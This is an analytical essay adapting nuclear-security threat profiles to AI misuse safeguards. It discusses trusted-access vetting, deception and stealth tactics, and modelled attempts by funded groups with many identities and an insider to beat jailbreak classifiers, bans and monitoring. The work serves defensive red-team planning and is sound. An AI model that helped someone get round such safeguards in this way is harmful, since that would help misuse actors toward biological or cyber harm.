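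Clymer and colleagues' safety case depends on the claim that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available. It supports this partly by asserting, in a single sentence, that no actor outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That may be true of a novice with $30,000, but a state team of the kind in RAND's highest categories might well be able to remove them. If that team passed the weights on, the novice would no longer need to spend any time evading the safeguards, so E(r) would fall to zero and the measurements of testers' hours would no longer be relevant.

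Some safeguards remain inside the weights. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning", which means further training by whoever holds the model. Filtering may stop someone who gives up after a weekend, but a patient adversary with suitable data and enough computing power can keep trying to undo it without triggering an alarm or a response.

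## Tactics and motivation

A patient user can keep trying until a safeguard fails. Lying convincingly to the developer may be faster, because developers now relax some safeguards for people they trust. Such deception is a tactic, and motivation affects whether someone will risk it under their own name.

### Force, stealth, deception and diversion

The IAEA lists tactics without defining them, so the definitions here follow ordinary usage. Attackers use force when they fight or break their way in, stealth when they try to avoid notice, and deception when they pass as somebody harmless, perhaps with a forged badge. In a diversion, they stage an incident elsewhere to draw the guards away.

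The IAEA's assessment list includes deception, but the tactics row of its model table has only stealth and force. A country that followed the table exactly could prepare its guards for intruders who climb the fence but not for a visitor with a fake delivery note. The US rule explicitly names deception.

| Tactic | At a nuclear site | On an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Fighting guards, breaking doors | No close counterpart; the nearest is making attempts in bulk without hiding them |
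| Stealth | Avoiding cameras and patrols | Keeping each account's activity too ordinary for monitoring to pick out |
| Deception | Passing as a worker or visitor | Giving a false identity or a false professional purpose |
| Diversion | Staging an incident elsewhere | Possibly, overloading human reviewers with false alarms |

A user can't overcome a model's refusal by force. Someone could break into the developer's network, but the security team handles that threat. The entry for diversion is speculative, and the tactic could work only where people review alerts by hand and can fall behind.

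Stealth and deception both have real counterparts in AI misuse, and they call for different defences. Closer monitoring makes stealth harder because it depends on going unobserved. A convincing lie still works when a reviewer examines the activity, and may even reassure the reviewer.

### Why developers have to decide whom to trust

In biology and cyber security, a criminal and a person whose job is to stop criminals may ask the same question. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that inspecting content is a poor way to control biological design tools, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new design will do. They propose verifying and monitoring users instead, through a three-tier system adapted from banks' checks against money laundering. In the first tier, research institutions vouch for researchers.

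A chatbot's classifier has an easier task because it has the text of the request, but developers still block a lot of legitimate work. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said that for requests with both good and bad uses, its models would give the public general insights but withhold step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory problems. This is a sensible way to stop novices, but it irritates virologists who need that help for legitimate work.

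Anthropic's newer models had the same problem. As of August 2026, Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the older Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Both companies address this with trusted access, which gives vetted users looser safeguards.

A user being vetted can lie about their identity, by giving a stolen, borrowed or invented name, or about their purpose, by giving a false reason for asking. Users who lie about their purpose may well give their own name. Checking a passport can expose a false identity but not a false purpose.

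Anthropic has already encountered both deceptive tactics and unclear motives. It says bad actors disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, describes several users whom Anthropic cut off in 2026. They had evaded its geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their biology work. Anthropic doesn't know whether they were trying to make a weapon.

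### Trusted access for biology

OpenAI has several access routes for biologists, and they mostly admit institutions. The *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form covers the company's mainline models. Applicants need a verifiable identity and affiliation, and authority to apply for their organisation. The research purpose has to fit the institution's mission, so a cancer institute that wanted help with crop diseases would presumably have to explain why.

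On the form, the organisation also confirms that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls on insider risk, and a named person who oversees the access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. A false statement on the form is a material breach of contract, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. These penalties would matter to a university's lawyers but probably not to someone planning a mass killing.

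OpenAI has separate rules for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised model for the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, business and enterprise customers can request it, and laboratories at American universities can apply through an academic plan, but buying a subscription isn't enough. *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's plan for defence against epidemics and biological attacks, names government science teams, national laboratories and nonprofit biosecurity groups among its "trusted defenders". OpenAI monitors their use and can narrow or revoke their access. The approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

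According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the vetted institutions get a "less restricted version" of the company's services. Anthropic is at an earlier stage. Its *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, announced that the company was working with the US government on a programme to give life sciences professionals access to its Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants.

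### Trusted access for cyber security

The cyber programmes are more open to individuals and more specific about evidence. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak has two. Many applicants are penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main evidence | What the developer relaxes |
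|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and perhaps a live selfie; for organisations, also registration details; a description of the work | Blocks on defensive work such as malware analysis |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also proof of security work, such as certifications or accreditation, and a statement that staff have had background checks | Blocks on authorised penetration testing and writing exploits |
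| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems; review in collaboration with the US government | Blocks on authorised testing of, for example, power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key; for organisations, details of their work and capabilities | Some refusals on some general models |
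| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Some refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra; access to specialised cyber models |

Both companies keep some safeguards. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off until an approved user switches them on. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier. It also forbids "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier, but a deceptive user won't state that intent.

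The government ID check described in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* helps establish who the applicant is, and the physical key makes it harder for a thief to use the account later. Certificates and published research show that the applicant is good at the work. To judge the applicant's purpose, developers rely heavily on what the applicant tells them, although Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

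Requiring proof of skill is effective against novices but much less so against experts. Suppose 100 malicious novices and 100 malicious experts apply for access, and the developer asks for professional certificates. If 1% of the novices can produce convincing ones and 90% of the experts have real ones, the developer admits one novice and 90 experts. If honest experts also pass 90% of the time, the developer can't use certificates to distinguish them from malicious experts. A developer that designed this check around the novice described in its threshold would think it worked very well, because it stops 99% of malicious novices.

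An organised group has more options than a lone applicant. A small testing firm without the better-known credentials can apply for Red Team Access if, among other things, it has been on a business register for at least a year and has two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee Anthropic's approval. It mostly takes time, money and people, which a profile that specifies only expertise leaves out. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, so persistence also helps.

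Verification can also go wrong without anyone lying. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process, withdrew access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, and invited their owners to apply again. Most of those people may have been genuine, but a developer still has to prepare for mistaken approvals, as well as for an employee who grants one improperly.

A false purpose is easier to spot after approval than before it. Someone who claimed to protect a hospital's network has to keep asking questions that fit that job, and a reviewer can check this if the requests are recorded, which is one reason to keep records. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, but makes an exception for internal use by organisations that already have an exemption. Without records, catching a false purpose depends more on the original approval decision.

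An adversary who is willing and able to lie can defeat an access check that would stop an otherwise identical adversary, so a profile used to test such checks needs to specify what deception the adversary can use. An adversary who may give a false purpose is much weaker than one who has a real job, real credentials and a year-old company, and the red team should know which of them it is playing.

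### What motivation changes

Motivation matters to safeguards because it influences which harm an adversary seeks, how long they will keep trying, and whether the prospect of being identified deters them.

AI frameworks already partly account for an actor's choice of harm, because they have separate thresholds for biological weapons and cyber attacks. A gang that wants a ransom needs a victim who can pay, so it will probably ask for help attacking computer networks rather than help with pathogens. Its motive determines which classifier screens its requests, but doesn't make that classifier any weaker.

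Motive is only a loose guide to persistence. A criminal who wants money may switch to another crime if safeguards add two months to the job. A person with a cause has fewer alternatives. But a state employee might work on the same target for years for a salary, without caring much about the result. Developers would do better to specify persistence directly than to infer it from a motive.

Motive matters most for deterrence, which works only on people who care about the consequences they would face. The IAEA's list of attributes includes dedication, which covers how averse the adversary is to risk and whether they would endanger their own life. AI developers rely on deterrence more than their published profiles suggest. For example, identity checks attach a name to an account, and OpenAI warns that it may notify the police in egregious cases of biological misuse.

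### Two actors of equal skill

Imagine two people with the same training in computer attacks, the same budget and the same access to a model. One wants to extort money from a water company. The other wants to poison the company's customers by tampering with its controls, and is willing to die. A simple model of the extortionist's decision is that they go ahead if

chance of success × value of success > chance of identification × cost of identification.

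Suppose an extortionist has a 20% chance of gaining $1 million, for an expected gain of $200,000. Prison and the loss of the money would be as bad as losing $2 million. With an anonymous account, the chance of identification is 5%, so the expected cost is $100,000 and the extortionist goes ahead. If an identity check raises that chance to 50%, the expected cost rises to $1 million and the extortionist gives up.

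A person willing to die in the attack has almost nothing to lose from being identified, at least once the attack is over. An identity check therefore adds almost no deterrent, and this person goes ahead with or without one.

| Safeguard | Person seeking profit | Person willing to die |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or classifier | Blocks a given request | Blocks the same request |
| Account ban | Adds cost, and may make another crime more attractive | Adds the same cost, but is less likely to end the project |
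| Identity check | May deter | Probably doesn't deter, but leaves a name for the police |
| Report to the police | The prospect may deter | Helps only if the police act before the attack |

A refusal works the same way against a person willing to die as against one who isn't, because the model responds to the request without access to the reason behind it. A developer can't count on an identity check to deter the person willing to die, but the check still has some value because an early arrest would end the plan. That value depends on how quickly the developer notices and the police respond, just as the defense of a nuclear site depends on how quickly guards respond.

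Even the extortionist may not stay deterred by an identity check. A convincing false identity might reduce the chance of identification to 5% again, making the crime worth attempting with no change in motive. Deception and motivation therefore need testing together.

### The objection that nobody can observe a motive

One view is that a profile should leave out motivation and concentrate on what people can do. A developer sees requests, payment details and perhaps a passport, but not why somebody wants an answer, and people may lie if asked. Guessing from a customer's religion, nationality or politics would treat many innocent people unfairly and still miss most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic couldn't establish what the blocked biology users wanted even after watching what they did.

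A misuse actor profile can specify motivation, although there is good reason not to guess the motives of individual customers. The profile describes the adversary that the safeguards must stop, so writing it doesn't require judging any actual person. The NRC requires nuclear plants to prepare for attackers who are willing to die, even though it doesn't know what the next attacker will want.

Leaving out motivation also tends to introduce an unstated assumption that adversaries mind getting caught. A developer makes this assumption when it counts bans, identity checks and police reports as defences against everyone. Most adversaries probably do mind, but the developer should write the assumption down so that others can challenge it.

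The IAEA treats the difficulty of observing motives as a reason to keep a capable adversary in the analysis. In paragraph 6.12, it cautions against dropping a highly capable adversary who merely seems uninterested. Officials should consider whether the motive they perceive is consistent with the consequences of the attack, and whether they have enough confidence in the data behind that judgement. Under paragraph 6.7, if a highly capable adversary's intention is unknown, the state should consider a design basis threat even for material or sites where the potential consequences are lower.

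An AI developer could follow the same rule. To leave out skilled people who would accept death or prison, for example, it would need good evidence that such people don't seek the harm in question. With a new model, a lack of known cases would be fairly weak evidence, because nobody could have misused the model before it existed.

Developers can also avoid most of the difficulty by specifying behaviour rather than motive. "Indifferent to being caught" is more useful than "ideologically motivated" because it describes how adversaries act when a safeguard might expose them. It covers both a person willing to die and a government hacker beyond the reach of foreign police, although their motives have little in common. Other behaviours a profile could specify are "returns after a ban" and "will apply under a real name".

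A red team can imitate an adversary who is indifferent to punishment. The testers could use their own identities, ignore warnings about the police, and continue until something stops them. The developer would then learn how much of its protection remains when the threat of punishment has no effect. It shouldn't assume that every adversary behaves this way. Such people are probably rare, and planning only for them would undervalue identity checks, which may deter a much larger number of ordinary criminals.

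Judging real customers by their behaviour can mislead, because concealment is a reason to investigate but only sometimes a sign of what a person wants. Many people hide their location for privacy, or because a service isn't available where they live. Anthropic acted against the biology users because they had concealed both their location and their purpose, which is more suspicious than concealing either one alone.

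### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (The Record, November 2026). A Futurism report that month on Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

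The theft strengthens the case for including patience and deception in a profile. People who will prepare for months and stage fake job interviews might also be willing to invent a research project or a security firm to get trusted access, but the theft is not evidence of how often applicants do this.

The case also complicates the comparison between the extortionist and the person willing to die. If the FBI is right, these attackers wanted money, yet the prospect of an American investigation evidently didn't stop them, presumably because their government protects them. A profile that classed them as "financially motivated" and assumed identity checks would deter them would be wrong. It would be more accurate to describe them as indifferent to identification by foreign police.

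The Binance theft is poor evidence about the misuse of public models because the hackers took over one of Binance's own AI tools. That was a failure of Binance's security, and it doesn't test whether a model developer's refusals, classifiers or access checks would have held. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the hackers could have carried out those steps even if every public model had refused to help.

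## A full adversary profile for one threshold

Patience, deception and fear of arrest are easier to judge together in a full adversary profile than one at a time. The model table in the IAEA guide's appendix can be adapted for AI. The threshold for helping novices make known biological weapons is a good test case because OpenAI and Anthropic both have a version of it.

### Three adversaries with the same expertise

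All the values in this table are illustrative. No developer has published such a profile, and better evidence might change any of the numbers.

| Row | Lone individual | Small funded group | Same group with a passive insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Help with a known biological weapon | Same | Same |
| Expertise | Basic technical background; can copy and vary published jailbreaks | Same for every member | Same |
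| Number | 1 | 6 | 6, plus the insider |
| Funding for getting past safeguards | $1,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Insider support | None | None | Passive, non-violent |
| Insider's job | None | None | Contractor who reviews monitoring alerts |
| Tactics | Stealth | Stealth and a false professional purpose | Same as the group |
| Planning skills | Works on one problem at a time | Can divide a project among members | Same, with knowledge of what monitoring looks for |
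| Pathway | Ordinary accounts, 3 identities | Ordinary accounts and trusted access, 20 identities | Same as the group |
| Software tools | Small open-weight model, about a year behind closed models | Large open-weight model on a rented server, about three months behind | Same as the group |
| Premises | Home | Rented | Rented |
| Persistence | Three months | One year | One year |
| Indifferent to being identified | No | No | No |
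| Influence over the supply chain | No | No | No |

The profile omits the IAEA's rows for weapons and explosives, and replaces willingness to die with indifference to being identified. The pathway row covers the kinds of account an adversary can use, instead of the roads, water and air listed for a nuclear site.

Several values differ between the lone individual and the group because they tend to change together. Six people can raise more money than one and keep a project going for longer. Adding an insider to the group gives a clearer comparison, because it improves the group's knowledge of the defences and leaves its other resources the same.

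Suppose each attempt to find a usable jailbreak costs $5 and has a one in 50,000 chance of success, and the developer bans an account after 100 failures. The lone individual can afford 200 attempts and has about a 0.4% chance of succeeding. The group could pay for 12,000 attempts, but its 20 identities run out after 2,000, so its chance is about 3.9%. Doubling the group's budget would not raise this chance unless it spent the extra money on more identities.

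The insider can tell the group which approaches tend to get through and what leads to a ban. If this makes each attempt five times as likely to work and each account last five times as long, the group's chance rises to about 63%. Either improvement alone would raise it to only 18%. A developer that accepts a 1% chance would pass its safeguards against the lone individual and fail them against both versions of the group, although every one of these people is a novice. (Like the earlier examples, this one treats attempts as independent.)

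### What would have to be stronger

The table below takes as its starting point safeguards that stop a novice who spends one evening on one account.

| Adversary | Safeguards that would have to be stronger | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Refusals and classifiers, to withstand months of attempts; bans, to withstand a user who returns twice | One tester with a basic technical background gets the budget, identities and open-weight model in the profile, and three months |
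| Small funded group | Monitoring, to connect separate accounts; access checks, to catch a false purpose | Six such testers share notes, divide a project among 20 identities and apply for trusted access with an invented purpose; experts judge whether the answers from both models together complete the project |
| Same group with a passive insider | Classifiers and monitoring, to work against people who know the rules; limits on what each contractor can see | A second, similar team does the same after a briefing from someone who reviews alerts; the developer then changes its rules and measures how long the briefing stays useful |

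To keep testers away from dangerous material, the developer can set the same safeguards to block a harmless subject of similar difficulty and have the testers pursue that subject.

Mock attacks at nuclear plants have had two problems that a developer could easily repeat. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, observed three inspections for its report *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). During a safety tour before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have told the guards what the attackers would target that evening. Similarly, a developer's monitoring staff shouldn't know which accounts belong to testers. The exercises also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attackers, so if that happened at the fence, the inner defences went untested. In the same way, if refusals stop every tester, the developer learns nothing about its monitoring, so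 some testers should start with the refusals switched off.

### Combining the worst values

A cautious developer might replace these adversaries with a single one that has the worst value in every row. Based on RAND's top category of attacker trying to steal model weights, it would have a thousand people, $1 billion, several years, an active insider and no fear of arrest. The worst value for expertise is a team of leading biologists, but the threshold is about novices, so the profile would no longer fit it. If the developer keeps the novice's education, the profile becomes implausible, because a weapons programme with $1 billion could hire biologists.

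Other values conflict too. An insider who fears identification is unlikely to join a plot that a thousand people know about.

The developer also couldn't use the test results to tell a large improvement from none. With 20 identities each and the insider's advice, a thousand people could make ten million attempts, and about a thousand would succeed. A classifier ten times as good would reduce that to about a hundred, so the adversary would still be almost certain to get through. The only safeguards likely to pass would refuse almost everyone, including vaccine researchers.

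The IAEA allows for caution more usefully, by letting officials adjust a realistic adversary for policy reasons after they have assembled it (paragraphs 6.17 to 6.21). They can raise a value because the data are poor or because they expect the threat to grow, and they may lower one because of cost. A developer could raise the group's persistence from one year to two because nobody has good figures, and write that reason next to the number.

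For new nuclear sites, the IAEA suggests that states consider designing against a stronger adversary than the current assessment indicates, because later upgrades are expensive. The case is even stronger for an open-weight model, because its developer can't upgrade the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded.

### Adversaries beyond the company's responsibility

The IAEA makes the state chiefly responsible for adversaries above a certain level of capability. American law has an older limit based partly on who the attackers are. Under the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967, 10 CFR 50.13), applicants for a reactor licence need not design against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". Regulators adopted the rule when they feared Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida.

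In its 2007 notice, the NRC said that "enemy of the state" and "beyond-DBT" are different concepts. The 1967 enemy-of-the-state rule was mainly about attacks that only a foreign military could typically carry out, whereas a design basis threat covers a range of capabilities, whatever the attackers' nationality or sponsor. When several members of the public asked the NRC to define where a plant's duty ends and the government's begins, the agency replied that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable". It said that the design basis threat was the largest adversary that private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against, partly because they cannot legally have the most powerful weapons. It expected guards to keep resisting a stronger force, with declining effectiveness.

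A limit for AI companies should also depend on capability, because a developer often can't tell who is behind an account. The NRC's point about weapons suggests that the limit might exclude adversaries a private company has no good defense against, such as one that can issue real passports in false names, compel an employee to cooperate and shield its own people from prosecution. For example, the company could be mainly responsible for groups with up to 30 people, $1 million, two years and one insider. The state would be mainly responsible for larger efforts and for any adversary with a government's powers. All three adversaries in the profile would remain the company's responsibility.

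Developers have already had to consider adversaries beyond such a limit. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. By February 2026, according to Zhang, the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would give such help.

A limit like this is useful only if a government agrees to take responsibility for attackers beyond it. Police and soldiers can come to a nuclear plant, but a government can't intervene in a chatbot conversation. It could instead warn the company about suspicious customers, watch for purchases of materials and make arrests. The company would still have to keep records and report what it saw. If a developer sets the limit by itself and no government accepts the rest, nobody is responsible for stopping the attackers beyond the limit, even though the developer has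 identified them.

### The 2006 audit

Whoever pays for the defences has a reason to want a weaker adversary in the profile. GAO examined how the NRC revised its design basis threat after the September 2001 attacks and found that the agency had left itself open to the suspicion that this interest had influenced the revision.

In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and affected states. Its threat assessment staff kept analysing intelligence while collecting the replies. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several weapons and the inclusion of an active, violent insider. It argued that some sites didn't have enough land to keep such a large bomb at a safe distance. It said that defending against one of the weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million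 a year.

The staff then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped some of the weapons, but kept the insider and one of the disputed weapons. The commissioners, who had the final vote, removed two more weapons, although the staff had strong intelligence for including them. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States and the other in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners also let plants treat an active insider as less likely if they had a programme of background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations.

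GAO called the overall process "generally logical and well defined", but concluded that it had made changes appear to depend on what the industry considered feasible. GAO did not establish that the industry had caused the changes. The number of attackers, perhaps the most important value, stayed as the staff had recommended. GAO accepted that commissioners could consider what private guards can reasonably do, but criticised them for having no explicit criteria for deciding this.

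NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. The agency said it had analysed the threat and collected comments at the same time to move faster after the attacks, and had since gone back to doing them in sequence. It also argued that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners, and that the voting record already gave their reasons. GAO had read that record and found that commissioners used different criteria.

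GAO later marked all three of its recommendations as implemented. The NRC had assigned industry feedback to other branches, which addresses much of the original complaint. It is less clear that the NRC carried out the recommendation on explicit criteria. GAO counted the 2007 rule as fulfilling it, but the NRC said in the notice for that rule that detailed criteria would be "unduly restrictive" and kept its discretion.

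The conflict of interest is greater at an AI company, which writes the profile, pays for the safeguards and runs many of the tests. The company could have one team describe the credible adversaries before another team estimates the cost of stopping them, and keep both documents. An outside reviewer could then see which adversaries the company dropped, and whether it dropped them because of evidence or cost.

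Nuclear plants will also take over leading force-on-force drills from the NRC by 2028, while the agency observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC (2026) says it will still review and approve the scenarios. It also estimates that its June 2026 proposal on security and staff drug testing would save the industry $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

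Edwin Lyman, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), argues that the proposal's only purpose is to save owners money. He adds that the NRC recently eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which housed the threat assessment staff at the time of GAO's audit. Lyman has wanted stricter rules for decades, but the shift towards operator-led drills is NRC policy, so AI companies should be careful about citing current nuclear practice as a model of independent testing.

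### One standard for every site

The NRC applies the same design basis threat to comparable sites, but other American agencies have their own. In *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, a set of University of Texas slides, Kuperman and Kirkham (2013) argued for a single standard wherever an attack could be catastrophic. They put the NRC's adversary at about five or six attackers and the Department of Energy's at about 20, though both figures are outside estimates of secret numbers.

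Kuperman and Kirkham thought different standards for such sites would make sense if the government had reliable intelligence about which sites attackers would choose, had strong grounds for expecting smaller attacking forces at some of them, could reliably predict how the consequences would compare, or provided backup at the less protected sites. They thought none of these conditions was met. They called government backup illusory, because a police SWAT team would take an hour and a half to arrive and a meltdown could take minutes. They proposed dividing one large threat into a smaller part for the operator to defend against and a larger part for government forces.

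Energy Department officials had already told GAO that the theft or detonation of a nuclear weapon would be "orders of magnitude" worse than sabotage at a reactor. NRC officials had pointed out that thieves have to fight their way out as well as in, while saboteurs who are willing to die only have to get in. These are good reasons for stronger defences at weapons sites, but they don't show that reactors should be defended against a quarter as many attackers.

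The case for one standard is stronger for AI services because an adversary can switch between them in minutes. If two models cross the same threshold and only one has safeguards designed to stop the funded group, the group will use the other. A common profile would reduce this problem. Developers and the government could also split responsibility for the profile, as Kuperman and Kirkham suggest, so that a small developer handles the weaker adversaries and gets government help with the stronger ones.

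### Many adversaries and no perimeter

Nuclear guards prepare for one attack at a time, and a force that can beat the strongest group in the description can usually beat a weaker one. An AI service may face hundreds of unconnected adversaries in the same week. Suppose 500 lone individuals and five funded groups without insiders try to get past the safeguards in a year. With the chances calculated earlier, about two of the individuals succeed each year, but one of the groups succeeds only about once in five years. The weaker adversary accounts for most of the successes, even though the safeguards passed against it. The two types would be equally dangerous overall only if a group were ten times as likely as an individual to turn the help into a weapon.

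An AI profile needs both the number of people in a group and the number of separate groups, but the IAEA's model table has a row only for the first.

An AI service also has no perimeter, and its adversaries are among its customers. Since a developer could defeat any adversary by refusing every request, the profile should come with a limit on how many legitimate requests the safeguards may block.

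### How often to review a profile

The IAEA's suggested interval of 12 to 18 months between reviews is too long for AI adversaries, whose abilities can change whenever someone releases a new model. Anthropic's policy had five versions in less than five months.

| Version | In effect from | A main change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, introducing Risk Reports and a safety roadmap |
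| 3.1 | 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrower circulation of complete Risk Reports among staff |

The interval between versions averaged about 33 days. Anthropic used to revise the policy much less often, with almost 13 months between versions 1.0 and 2.0. These revisions aren't quite comparable to the reviews the IAEA recommends, because a review of the threat may end without any revision, and Anthropic was editing a whole policy. Of versions 3.1 to 3.3, only 3.3 changed a misuse threshold, according to Anthropic's summaries.

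If the adversary profile changes every month, a developer can't easily tell whether a better test result comes from stronger safeguards or a weaker adversary. The NRC has dealt with this problem by reviewing the threat more often than it revises the design basis threat. By 2006 it was doing reviews twice a year, but it had made only two revisions since the late 1970s. After the 2003 revision, the commissioners wanted a period of "regulatory stability" so that plants could adapt.

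An AI developer could likewise keep a profile fixed for several months unless something important happens. The IAEA lists events that should prompt an early review, including any attack that significantly changes the perceived threat, even one unrelated to nuclear material. For AI, such events might include a more capable model from the developer, a new leading open-weight model, or a published universal jailbreak. The IAEA also suggests setting alert levels in advance, each with extra measures that operators must take. When a universal jailbreak becomes public, for example, a developer could tighten its classifiers and pause new approvals for trusted access before revising the profile.

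### Publishing the profile

The IAEA advises states to protect a design basis threat as sensitive information. If adversaries knew that an AI developer's tests assumed an adversary with 20 identities and one year, they could plan for 30 and two years. Naming the insider's job would also show them whom to approach.

Secrecy makes a profile harder to trust. GAO found that secrecy had made it hard for the NRC to ease public concern about security at nuclear plants. Secrecy can also give some outsiders more say than others. Before the 2007 rule, the NRC showed drafts of the secret details to industry representatives and to two states, New Jersey and Illinois. The NRC said they had clearance and needed the information, but critics accused it of making rules in secret. The agency answered, correctly, that the public could still comment on how many attackers or what weapons a plant should prepare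 for, but such comments are less useful from people who don't know the current values.

Publishing the attributes' names and rough ranges for most of them would probably do little harm. RAND has already done this for people trying to steal model weights. An adversary who reads that a developer prepares for "one to ten people" learns very little about how to get past a classifier. Outsiders could still notice if a developer left out an attribute or prepared only for lone individuals. Developers could confidentially give outside reviewers the exact values, the insider's job and the results that reveal weaknesses.

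The developer should also finalize the profile before testing starts. Zhang compares this to the plans that medical researchers write before a trial so that they can't change the question after seeing the results. The developer could give the full profile to an outside reviewer beforehand. If the safeguards then failed against a group of six people, the developer couldn't quietly reduce the group size in the profile to three.
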